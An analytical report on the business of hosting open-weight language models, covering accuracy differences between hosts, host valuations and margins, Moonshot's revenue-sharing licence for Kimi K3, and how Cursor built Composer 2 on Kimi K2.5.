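Customers who choose a host on price and speed may not get the model they expect. In August 2025, shortly after gpt-oss-120b was released, Artificial Analysis ran the same tests on the model at several hosts. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, highlighted surprising differences in the results, which were largest on AIME 2025 problems. Chance alone is unlikely to explain these differences, because Artificial Analysis averaged 32 attempts per host.

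A year later, Artificial Analysis (2026) turned these comparisons into a regular index. It first runs the official weights on machines it rents or borrows, following the developer's recommended settings, and then gives the same questions to each host. The three tests cover correct use of software tools, difficult academic questions, and questions about documents totalling around 100,000 tokens. For each test, Artificial Analysis divides the host's score by the score from its own run, and then it averages the three results.

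Tool use caused some of the largest differences for gpt-oss-120b. To use a tool such as a calendar, the model writes a request in a set format, which the host's software must read and pass on. Some hosts scored 22% on the tool-use test, compared with 37% for the reference copy. A host that scored 22% would get an overall result of about 86% even if it matched the reference on everything else.

Other hosts cut off long documents or produced much less reasoning at the same setting. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* also lists compression and limits on answer length as possible causes. Cloudflare accepts 116,000 tokens at a time, while most hosts accept 131,000, and this lower limit may have hurt its performance on the long documents.

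DeepInfra sells two versions of the model. The standard one produces 45 tokens a second with 97% accuracy, while the Turbo version produces 180 with 84% accuracy. SambaNova runs the model much faster than either and reaches 98%, and CoreWeave reaches 98% at the lowest price. Low prices and high speeds therefore don't require poor accuracy, and some of the inaccuracy probably comes from mistakes that hosts could fix.

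Hosts differ less on some other models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, where most hosts matched the reference copy in the August tests. With GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, the strictest limits on answer length cut the score on academic questions to half the reference copy's or less.

Developers have a reason to care how hosts run their models, because customers may blame the model for a host's mistake. In 2025, after some hosts of its Kimi K2 model handled tools badly, Moonshot published K2 Vendor Verifier, a test that sends the same requests to different hosts and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. Artificial Analysis publishes the exact commands it uses to run its reference copies, so a host can find out where its set-up differs.

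A host that scores well one day may be unreliable on another. AIMultiple, a technology research firm, sent 108 questions to each of several hosts every five minutes. Throughout 26 October, Fireworks failed to give a final answer to most of the questions, for reasons AIMultiple never learned, although its service was unavailable for only about a minute.

Customers also have to trust hosts with their data. Together AI told customers in *Security event* (2026) that some of the prompts they had sent in June and July had leaked. Nexithon Technologies' *Fireworks AI Wants $40 Billion. Its Last Revenue Number Is From July* (2026) reports that an intruder used Fireworks' internal credentials to reach settings in some customers' model tests. Large clouds can charge more than the cheapest hosts partly because many companies already trust them with sensitive data.

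### Revenue, margins and valuations

Hosting has grown quickly. Fireworks (2026) announced in July that its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had passed $1 billion, five times the level at its previous funding round. Investors valued it at $17.5 billion. Nexithon Technologies, citing Business Insider, reports that by October the company was seeking a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion.

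Baseten's valuation rose from $5 billion in January to $13 billion in June. *Baseten valuation could hit $30bn in a $2bn, two-price round* (Dina, 2026) reported in November that the company planned to raise another $2 billion. In December it raised $3 billion, partly at a valuation of $26 billion and partly at $30 billion, according to *Baseten Raises $3 Billion at $30 Billion Valuation* (Faisal, 2026). Baseten told investors that its recurring revenue had tripled since June. It gave no total, but Sacra estimates that annualised revenue was already $600 million in March.

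Together raised $800 million in July at a valuation of $8.3 billion, Verdict reports. Its annual bookings had passed $1.15 billion. Bookings are orders that customers have signed, so they can be well above the revenue a company has earned.

| Host | Latest valuation | Sales | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | $17.5 billion (July 2026) | Over $1 billion annualised revenue (July) | About 50%, Sacra's estimate |
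| Baseten | $30 billion (December 2026) | $600 million annualised revenue (March), Sacra's estimate | Not published |
| Together | $8.3 billion (July 2026) | Over $1.15 billion annual bookings | About 45%, Sacra's estimate |
| Cerebras | Traded on the stock market | $141.9 million cloud revenue in the third quarter | 20% for the whole company |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, which is mainly chips. Sacra compares Fireworks's 50% with the more than 70% typical of subscription software, and says the company is aiming for 60%. If a host with a 50% margin sold only gpt-oss-120b at 20 cents on rented B200s, it would be using about 31% of their capacity. Real hosts also sell larger models and give discounts, so this check is rough, but it suggests the estimated margins are plausible.

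Cerebras must publish audited annual accounts and quarterly results, so its figures are more reliable than those for the start-ups. Its cloud business had a gross margin of 49% in the first quarter of 2026, according to GamesBeat's *Cerebras reports revenue up 92% and $14M net loss in first quarter*. The margin for the whole company then fell sharply, and Cerebras reported 14% for the second quarter under standard accounting rules, or 41% by its own measure, which excludes items such as shares given to employees.

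24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Cerebras's cloud revenue reached $141.9 million in the third quarter, up 265% in a year, while hardware sales shrank. The gross margin was 20%, below the 35.7% that analysts had expected, according to Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026). Cerebras made a loss in all three quarters. These results cover the whole business, so they don't show how much it earns or loses on open models.

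### Who gets the savings

Nagle and Yue argue that competition among hosts keeps prices low and so passes most of the benefit to customers. Using data from OpenRouter, they found that open models cost about 84% less than closed ones on average, weighted by use. A host that charged much more than its rivals for identical weights would lose customers unless it offered better speed, accuracy or service.

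The prices of gpt-oss-120b support this. A million tokens from o4-mini cost $1.47 in August 2025, assuming eight input tokens for every output token. A customer who switched to gpt-oss-120b at today's typical price of 20 cents would save $1.27. A host with a 50% gross margin would keep 10 cents. The customer gets about 93% of the combined gain, and most of that money would otherwise have gone to OpenAI.

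This estimate depends on what the customer would have done without gpt-oss-120b. Someone who would have chosen another cheap open model saves little, but the host still earns its margin. Competition explains only part of the 84% price gap, because open and closed models differ in size and closed developers have to recover the cost of training. OpenRouter also handled just under 1% of the market, and its customers can switch hosts unusually easily.

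Prices also provide some evidence that competition is weaker than the number of hosts suggests. The typical input price of gpt-oss-120b is the same as at launch, and the output price has fallen by only 13%, even though newer chips produce tokens much more cheaply. Average hosts have passed on little of that saving to their customers, though customers who moved to CoreWeave or DeepInfra have received a lot of it.

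Revenue per unit of inference fell at Baseten but rose at Fireworks. Baseten's *Announcing our Series F* says revenue grew 20-fold in a year while the amount of inference grew 40-fold, so revenue per unit halved, as one would expect if competition forced the company to pass on lower costs. At Fireworks, revenue grew fivefold while daily tokens rose from 15 trillion to more than 40 trillion, so revenue per million tokens almost doubled, from about 3.7 cents to 6.8 cents.

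One likely reason is that Fireworks mostly runs custom models. They account for more than 95% of its tokens, according to Nexithon Technologies, and its customers include Uber, Shopify and the coding company Cursor. A customer using gpt-oss-120b can switch hosts by changing a few lines of code, but a customer that has trained its own version with a host's tools and reserved chips to run it needs more time and testing to move. Nagle and Yue left fine-tuned models out of their study, so their evidence of strong competition doesn't cover most of Fireworks' business.

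High valuations don't show whether hosts benefit, either. At $40 billion, Fireworks would be worth 40 times its annualised revenue in July, and about 80 times its gross profit if Sacra's estimate is right. Investors are betting that hosts will earn much more in future, either by growing or by charging more for services that rivals cannot easily copy.

Chip owners also take a large part of what customers pay. The B200 that rents for $4.99 an hour costs a large cloud company about $1.73 an hour to own, so the owner keeps almost two thirds of the rent. Relying on other owners can be expensive even for a company that designs its own hardware. Cerebras ran short of capacity in the second quarter and leased back some of its systems from its own cloud customers, which Webull reports cut Cerebras's gross margin by about five percentage points.

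Besides supplying chips, Nvidia has invested in Fireworks, Baseten and Together. Hosts can keep more of their revenue by owning chips, but then they have to pay for them even when demand falls. Together is moving toward owning chips. In August it agreed a partnership with the Saudi company Humain for 120,000 chips, which Together expects to bring in $5 billion a year once they are all running.

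## A licence that charges hosts: Kimi K3

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up that the researcher Yang Zhilin founded in 2023, let hosts sell its Kimi K2 model without paying, as OpenAI does with gpt-oss-120b. Moonshot's new licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosts to make a deal with the company before they can sell the model.

### Eleven days of exclusive access

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and at first offered it only through its own services, according to the technology blog Interconnected. Within days the company ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers. It published the weights on 27 July, as it had promised at launch.

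Releasing K3's weights lets other companies serve customers that Moonshot cannot. US export controls have restricted Chinese developers' access to advanced AI chips since 2022. American hosts can buy those chips, download K3 and serve the customers waiting to pay for it, which is the advantage Kyle Chan described to Krywko. Interconnected points out that a release also reaches customers who would never send sensitive data to a Chinese company.

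Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed. According to Interconnected, the model attracted so little interest that the company decided to release the weights of later ones. Programmers in the United States then began using Kimi models because they were cheap and good at coding.

The drawback is that hosts compete with Moonshot for its most valuable customers. About 70% of its revenue comes from businesses that connect their own software to its models, according to DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI welcomes Musk challenge as enterprise API revenue hits 70%* (2026). *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the company's annual recurring revenue at $300 million in June. These figures suggest that around $210 million a year came from the service that hosts can most easily copy.

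Moonshot also needed to show investors that its popularity could bring in money. Stanciuc reports that a new funding round valued the company at more than $30 billion, about 100 times its June revenue, and that it was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong. It filed a confidential application there around the start of September, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026).

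### The machine K3 needs

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot distributes most of them at 4 bits each. The memory they need is:

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 TB

The actual download is 1.56 TB. Part of the difference comes from the number format, MXFP4, which adds an 8-bit scale for every 32 weights. This brings the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to 1.49 TB. The remaining 70 GB or so probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot stores at higher precision.

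K3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 896 experts, of which 16 process each token. About 104 billion parameters are active at a time, less than 4% of the total, but the hardware has to hold all the parameters in memory. The files would fill 19 and a half H100 chips. Even a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have at most 192 GB each, would have slightly too little memory.

HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS*, a guide by Amazon engineers, therefore uses a server with eight B300s. Each has up to 288 GB of memory, or about 2.3 TB in total, which leaves room for the calculations the model stores for each user's text. Amazon's customers must reserve such a server in advance.

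Renting a B200 cost $4.99 an hour in early 2026, so eight chips would cost $40 an hour, or about $350,000 a year. B300s probably cost more. At the B200 rate, a university group could afford to test K3 for a day, for just under $1,000, but retraining it would take far more chips. The common training set-up described earlier uses 16 bytes per parameter, so it would need 45 TB of memory, or 156 B300s.

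Companies that can afford a server may still find it cheaper to pay Moonshot per token. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which averages $4.33 per million tokens if there are eight input tokens for every output token. A company paying $40 an hour for its own server would have to process more than 9.2 million tokens an hour, day and night, to beat that price. The threshold would be higher if the company could get a discount from Moonshot on repeated text.

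Hosts can spread the cost over many customers. CoreWeave runs each copy of K3 on at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, so a rack of 72 can hold nine copies. It tested the model on 16 chips with up to 32 simultaneous users. At 32 users, GB300s processed 198,000 tokens a minute per chip, while the older GB200s processed 64,000 and became too slow for interactive use. The test reused stored calculations for 95% of the input, so ordinary traffic would probably be slower on both. Hosts with the newest chips can still serve about twice as many users at once, which favours companies that can afford to replace their hardware often.

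### Who needs Moonshot's permission

The *Kimi K3 License* (2026) starts much like the MIT licence, by letting anyone use, modify and sell the model. Its main restriction is on "Model as a Service" businesses, which Moonshot defines as companies that let others run or fine-tune a language model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. If such a company and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 consecutive months, it must sign a separate agreement before using K3 or a derivative commercially.

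The threshold counts all revenue, including sales unrelated to K3. Fireworks, which has more than $1 billion in annual revenue, reaches it in about a week. A small host that belonged to a large industrial group would also need an agreement. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud company that sells access to models already exceeds it.

Moonshot makes two exceptions to its definition. The first covers products that use the model only within particular features, which would probably include an app that summarises contracts. The second covers services that only pass requests to models hosted elsewhere, as OpenRouter does.

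The July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 had no such clause for hosts. *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, an entry in the software licence database ScanCode LicenseDB, classes the licence as permissive and includes its full text.

| Use | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| A company runs the model for its own staff | No special conditions | No special conditions |
| A host sells access, with revenue of $20 million or less over 12 months | No agreement needed | No agreement needed |
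| A host sells access, with revenue above $20 million over 12 months | No agreement needed | Separate agreement with Moonshot |
| A commercial product has over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Must display "Kimi K2" | Must display "Kimi K3" |

Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that Moonshot called the K2 licence a modified MIT licence but has dropped that description for K3. Moonshot also consistently calls K3 open-weight rather than open-source.

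Companies with large products don't have to display the name if they get K3 from Moonshot or from a host that Moonshot has certified. This gives hosts another reason to cooperate with Moonshot, since only certified hosts can offer big customers this exemption.

CoreWeave rents out chips by the hour and tells customers to bring their own copy of K3 and their own licence. A bank that used this service only for its own staff would not need an agreement with Moonshot. It is less clear whether CoreWeave, which also sells access to other models by the token, would itself be making commercial use of K3. Lambert's warning that courts have never considered many custom licence terms applies here too.

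### Up to 30% of revenue

On the day K3 was released, Willison found seven providers offering it on OpenRouter, most of them at the same prices as Moonshot. By 30 July, business customers could also use K3 through Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Microsoft handles purchasing and billing, while Fireworks provides the software and reserved capacity that run the model.

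The published licence does not mention revenue sharing or any price. Those terms are in the separate, private agreements. In late August, three people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and wanted up to 30% of their revenue from K3 services. They also said Moonshot had signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3 revenue* carries the Reuters report.

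A fee like this raises the lowest price at which a host can break even:

Break-even price = cost of serving the customer ÷ (1 − Moonshot's share)

If Moonshot takes 30% of revenue, the host has to charge at least 1.43 times its other costs to break even. Suppose it sells $100 worth of K3 tokens and spends $50 on serving them, which matches Sacra's estimate of a 50% gross margin for Fireworks. After paying Moonshot $30, it has $20 left for salaries, sales and profit.

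The next table shows what Moonshot would earn from the same $100 of sales, assuming that its own costs are also $50.

| Who serves the customer | Moonshot earns with no fee | Moonshot earns with a 30% fee |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | $50 | $50 |
| A large host | $0 | $30 |
| Nobody, because Moonshot is out of capacity | $0 | $0 |

Moonshot gains $30 from each customer who goes to a host when its own chips are fully in use, but loses $20 when it has chips to spare, so the licence suits it best while it is short of chips. For its fees to match its total revenue in June, hosts would need to sell $1 billion worth of K3 tokens a year, about as much as Fireworks sells across all its models.

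The fee could also weaken the price competition that made gpt-oss-120b cheap. Large hosts cannot cut their prices as far when they owe part of each sale to Moonshot, which pays no fee on its own sales. The matching prices on OpenRouter fit this explanation, but hosts may have just copied Moonshot's price list on the first day.

One of Reuters' sources said the two sides still had to settle the split, access to data and how to audit token use. Downloaded weights send no usage data to their developer, so Moonshot would have to rely on each host's own count of the tokens it sold. Checking that count could require access to the host's records, which the host's customers may not want a Chinese company to see.

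### What Amazon and others agreed to

K3 appeared in September on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for selling access to models. 吕 (2026) wrote in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that this put the expected revenue sharing into effect, with payments based on how much customers use the model. TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* gives the same account, but the two reports share much of their wording and may have the same source. Neither gives the percentage of revenue shared.

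The evidence for the various terms differs in strength:

| Term or agreement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Hosts with over $20 million in revenue need an agreement | Moonshot's published licence |
| Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, shares revenue with Moonshot | Chinasoft's own disclosure, without the percentage |
| Amazon shares revenue based on use | Two Chinese news reports, without the percentage |
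| Alibaba's cloud business has a similar arrangement | Information from Alibaba Cloud, according to the same two reports |
| Moonshot wants up to 30% | Unnamed people who spoke to Reuters |
| Microsoft and Google share revenue with Moonshot | None; Reuters reported early talks in August |

So Moonshot can earn income from hosts by contract, and at least one company has confirmed using this arrangement. Moonshot reportedly asked for up to 30%, but a customer as large as Amazon may have negotiated a lower rate.

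Amazon can also earn money from K3 without selling tokens, by renting out the servers that run it. A guide by its engineers explains how customers can download the weights and run the model on these servers. Moonshot earns nothing from this if the customer uses K3 only internally.

Customers who buy access from a host can also face restrictions that do not apply to downloaded weights. Databricks, a data company that Chan had expected to host K3, calls the Kimi models on its service "proprietary". Its terms forbid customers from using the models or their output to build a competing product or distil a competing model. The public K3 licence contains no such ban. Databricks does not say whether Moonshot asked for the ban, but contracts with hosts would give Moonshot a chance to limit the kind of copying that DeepSeek allowed with R1.

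### K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's stricter licence

Moonshot followed the same sequence with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, launching it through its own services on 23 October and promising the weights by 4 November. This gave Moonshot up to twelve days without competition from hosts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training after the pretraining stage. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' main index at launch.

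Nobody can recall weights once others have downloaded them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot said it had reduced the model's hacking ability before the release.

K3.1 Pro has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as K3, with about 104 billion active, so a host with enough memory for one should be able to run the other. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) adds that Huawei has announced support for the model on its own chips. This could help Chinese hosts that have trouble getting Nvidia chips. TechNode gives no licence terms, so the evidence that large hosts need an agreement covers only K3.

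Alibaba, one of Moonshot's investors, took a similar approach within weeks of K3's release. In August, Reuters' sources said it planned to ask large users of its next open-weight model for a share of revenue but had not set a rate (Deccan Chronicle, *Alibaba Plans To Charge Big Users of Its Next Open-Source AI Model*). By 13 August, Alibaba had released a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 model under its own licence instead of Apache 2.0.

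This licence's revenue threshold of $50 million is higher than Moonshot's, but the licence covers more kinds of business. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) reports that the licence applies to coding assistants as well as hosts. Moonshot's clause probably wouldn't apply to many coding assistants, because they use the model only within their own product.

Alibaba kept Apache 2.0 for the smaller Qwen3.8-27B. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* interprets this as a way to win customers, because developers that start with the free model and need the large one as they grow would either pay for Alibaba's cloud service or negotiate a licence.

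The sizes of the two models make this split practical. At 4 bits, the 27-billion-parameter model takes up 13.5 GB and fits on a good gaming graphics card, so Alibaba could hardly track everyone who runs it. The large model needs at least 1.2 TB, and HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Deploying Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod with vLLM* uses the same eight-chip server as the guide to K3. Most people can use a model that large only through a host, and large hosts are few and easy to identify. A developer can therefore collect fees on its largest models while still letting its small ones circulate freely.

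### Why a contract is easier to block

Moonshot's agreements could create a legal problem for American hosts, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might put the company on a trade blacklist. US officials accuse it of using Anthropic's Fable model to help create K3 and of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally. Moonshot denies that distillation (training on another model's outputs) explains K3's performance and credits changes to the model's design.

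Interconnected argues that the new licence makes such a blacklist more effective. A host that sold K2 could download the files, run them on its own machines and never deal with Moonshot. Peter Harrell, an expert on trade controls who served in the Biden administration, thinks it is unclear whether courts would let the government ban that. They might treat a download as a transfer of information rather than a service or a business transaction, and transfers of information are exempt from some controls.

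That defence is much weaker for a host that has signed a contract and sends Moonshot part of its revenue. Interconnected argues that sharing revenue exposes the arrangement to regulation. Under the ICTS rule, the Commerce Department can block technology transactions with companies from countries it considers foreign adversaries if it finds a risk to national security, and a revenue-sharing agreement is hard to describe as anything other than a transaction. If the government instead put Moonshot on a sanctions list, paying it would clearly count as doing business with it.

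A host that had already downloaded K3 would still have the files after such a ban. But it could no longer lawfully pay Moonshot, and selling access without an agreement would breach the licence. The host would probably have to withdraw K3, even if a court would have let it keep selling K2.

Harrell says only that the law is unclear, so hosts that never sign anything also face some risk. Amazon presumably considered that risk acceptable, since it added K3 to Bedrock two months after Bessent's threat. Tian Feng, who once headed a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, argues in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that revenue sharing is an advantage because it gives the clouds a lasting interest in the model's success (*US cloud giants in talks to host China’s Kimi K3*, 2026). If he is right, American clouds would have a financial reason to oppose a ban.

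The contract problem does not affect hosts below the $20 million threshold or companies that run K3 only for themselves. They need no agreement, so they can still rely on Harrell's argument about downloads. A bank worried about losing access to K3 would be in a stronger legal position running it on its own server than as a customer of a large host, though it would have to justify paying at least $350,000 a year.

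## Building a product model on another firm's weights: Cursor's Composer 2

A company with its own customers can retrain an open-weight model and use the result in its product. The American start-up Cursor did this in March 2026 with Composer 2. Cursor makes a program in which developers ask an AI agent to write and edit code. The program also offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell competing coding tools. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Cursor had more than a million daily users but was losing money on consumer subscriptions.

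With its own model, Cursor could charge much less. Composer 2 launched at an average of $0.72 per million tokens, assuming eight input tokens for every output token, compared with $3.89 for GPT-5.4 and $7.22 for Claude Opus 4.6. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, compares a model to a storage drive with limited space. He says Cursor needs its model only for software engineering, so it can fill all the space with that and run a smaller model.

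### Choosing a base

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor's researchers chose a base model and names three Chinese candidates: Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5. The researchers ignored the candidates' scores as coding agents, because reinforcement learning can drastically change how well a model does that work. They ran three tests of their own instead.

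FreshBench consists of factual questions about programming, which Cursor collected from tasks where an earlier Composer model had to search the web or read a software library's code. In the second test, the model receives a file and a long series of edits and must produce the final version, and the score is the number of wrong characters. The third measures how well the model predicts Cursor's private code, using the same loss as in distillation, summed over all the code.

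| Candidate | FreshBench (higher is better) | Errors after many edits (lower is better) | Total loss on Cursor's code (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |

DeepSeek's model did best on two of the three tests, but Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, citing its strong general performance and its efficiency on Cursor's systems. K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token.

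VentureBeat argues that American developers offered no good alternative. Meta's Llama 4 had disappointed, Google's largest Gemma 3 model had only 27 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses just 5.1 billion parameters per token. VentureBeat also says OpenAI's open models are likely to lose abilities during heavy retraining, but it cites only their reputation among developers as evidence. Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Super eight days before Composer 2, too late for Cursor to use it.

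### Continued pretraining on code

Cursor first continued K2.5's pretraining on a large body of text, most of it code. It trained mostly on passages of 32,000 tokens, then on passages of 256,000 so that the model could handle large projects, and finished with a short round of fine-tuning on coding tasks. Cassano says the amount of text was close to what developers use for pretraining, but Cursor has not published a token count.

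To check whether this stage was worthwhile, the team ran a smaller experiment on Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 30 billion parameters. They gave one copy a small amount of continued pretraining, another a medium amount and a third a large amount. All three then went through the same brief fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The better a copy predicted code before reinforcement learning, the higher its reward afterwards.

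This result supports Cursor's decision to spend heavily on continued pretraining, although three copies of one small model are limited evidence about a model with a trillion parameters. The experiment also cannot show how much of Composer 2's improvement came from continued pretraining rather than reinforcement learning.

The released weights made the experiment cheaper, because Cursor could test its method on a free Qwen model and then apply it to a free Kimi model more than 30 times as large.

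### Practice in simulated coding sessions

For reinforcement learning, Cursor built copies of the environment its customers work in. The model attempts each coding task several times and can read and edit files, run commands, and search the project or the web. Cursor scores the code on whether it works, how concise it is and how well it follows good engineering practice.

The training software compares each attempt with the others at the same task, much as GRPO did in the Qwen experiments. GRPO divides the differences by their standard deviation, and Cursor left out this step because it can exaggerate trivial differences. Suppose four attempts all work, but one has slightly worse style:

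| Rewards | Advantage of the last attempt, GRPO | Advantage of the last attempt, Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0.98 | −1.73 | −0.015 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | −1.73 | −0.75 |

With GRPO's formula, the model would learn to avoid a small lapse in style as strongly as a program that does not work.

Cursor also subtracts a penalty for effort, so that the model answers easy requests quickly:

Penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) ÷ (k × (1 − q))

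Here x is a weighted count of tokens, tool calls and turns, and Cursor keeps the settings k and q private. If k were 1 and q were 0.5, raising x from 0 to 3 would add 2 to the penalty, while raising it from 99 to 102 would add only 0.3. The penalty for extra work is therefore large on a short task but small on one that already needs hundreds of steps.

Long tasks can fill the model's memory, so Composer 2 learns to summarise its work and continue from the summary. The reward for the finished task also applies to the summaries, which teaches the model what to keep. VentureBeat reports that this training halved the errors caused by compressing earlier work, compared with a carefully written instruction to summarise.

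Researchers studying Qwen had asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it use what it already knows more reliably. In Cursor's training run, both the average attempt and the best of several attempts improved. This suggests the model learned to solve some tasks it could not solve before, although Cursor published these results only for its own test problems.

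This work required far more than the downloaded weights. Cursor's system can run hundreds of thousands of virtual computers, each with its own copy of a software project. The model ran on separate groups of chips that Fireworks managed. Cassano says Cursor could have built its own software for running the model but preferred to have its engineers work on training.

After every training step, Cursor had to send the new weights to Fireworks' machines in the United States and Europe. It sent only the changes, which compressed to a few gigabytes, so the two companies could use several smaller groups of chips instead of a single large one, which Cassano says is hard to find. When few customers were online, Cursor also borrowed chips that normally served its previous model.

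### Gains over the original Kimi model

The table shows Cursor's results, with scores from each model's own developer in brackets where Cursor lists them.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

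Composer 2 scored 25.3 points higher than its base model, K2.5, on CursorBench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests models on fixing bugs in public software projects, it scored 8.6 points above Cursor's measurement of K2.5 but only 0.7 above Moonshot's. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it scored 14.4 points above Cursor's measurement and 10.9 above Moonshot's.

Cursor built its CursorBench test from its engineers' real coding sessions. A typical request has 390 characters and requires changes to 181 lines of code, while the typical fix in two versions of SWE-bench changes 7 to 10 lines. The test may therefore be closer to ordinary work, and because it is private, other developers cannot have trained on it. But Composer 2 was trained extensively with Cursor's tools and K2.5 was not, so the score measures how well a model works inside Cursor more than how well it writes code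 in general.

Another test that Cursor did not design shows a large gain. Synopticon Research reports that K2.5 scored 19% and Composer 2 76% on tasks for Next.js, a popular tool for building websites. With documentation, Composer 2 reached 95% and Claude 100%. Retraining clearly improved K2.5, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the test.

### The training that Cursor avoided

Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, then continued with about 15 trillion tokens of text and images to make K2.5. Using the formula for training cost:

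6 × 32 billion × 30.5 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations

At Olmo 3's training cost per operation, this comes to about $11 million. Moonshot also paid for data, failed experiments and researchers, so the total cost Cursor avoided was much higher.

Soon after the launch, Lee Robinson, who works on model behaviour at Cursor, wrote that only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from the base model. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger included Robinson's post in one of his own (Sanger, 2026). If the base model took 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations, Cursor's own training took about three times as many, or 1.8 × 10²⁵, which would cost around $32 million at the same rate.

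That amount is plausible. At Olmo 3's training speed, 10,000 H100 chips would need about 67 days. Cassano says Cursor has tens of thousands of chips, and it trained Composer 2 on Nvidia's newer, faster ones. But outsiders cannot check Robinson's figure without a token count. He also didn't say whether the quarter he attributes to the base includes Kimi K2's pretraining. If it covers only the later 15 trillion tokens, Cursor's share would be about half as large.

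Even if Robinson is right that K2.5 accounts for a quarter of the computation used to train Composer 2, K2.5 may account for more than a quarter of its ability. K2.5 could already program when Cursor got it, and Cursor used the other three quarters to make it better at one kind of work.

The time Cursor saved was probably worth more to a company valued at $29.3 billion than the $11 million it saved on computation. Cassano says that learning to pretrain a model before moving on to the later stages would have taken a very long time. Starting with the later stages gave Cursor a useful model quickly, and he hoped that future versions would use Cursor's own base.

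### Who revealed the base model

Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2 on 19 March. According to VentureBeat, a developer called Fynn intercepted requests Cursor's program was sending and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". His post about it received 2.6 million views. Robinson confirmed the connection within hours, and Sanger admitted that leaving Kimi out of the announcement was a mistake. The Decoder credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery, but VentureBeat's account is more specific.

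Critics also asked whether Cursor had broken Moonshot's licence. Kimi K2's licence requires large commercial products to display the model's name, and Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a similar attribution clause for K2.5. Cursor had a million daily users and about 50,000 business customers, so it was probably large enough for such a clause to apply.

Robinson replied that Cursor was following the licence through Fireworks. Moonshot supported him, congratulating Cursor and saying that the company used K2.5 on Fireworks' platform "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). The companies have not published the terms, so it is unclear whether Moonshot had waived the naming requirement in advance or how much Moonshot was paid. Moonshot later included a similar exemption in K3's public licence.

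The dispute hurt Cursor's credibility somewhat but did the company little other harm. Cursor's summary of its technical report, *A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush), names K2.5 and thanks both the Kimi team and Fireworks. Moonshot got publicity and perhaps some revenue. Fireworks got a large customer whose model is hard to move elsewhere.

Cursor, in turn, got a model that no other company can sell, because it has kept Composer's weights private and offers the model only in its own products. No other host can undercut its price for Composer, whereas twenty hosts can undercut each other on gpt-oss-120b.

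### Harvey's legal model and Cognition's coding models

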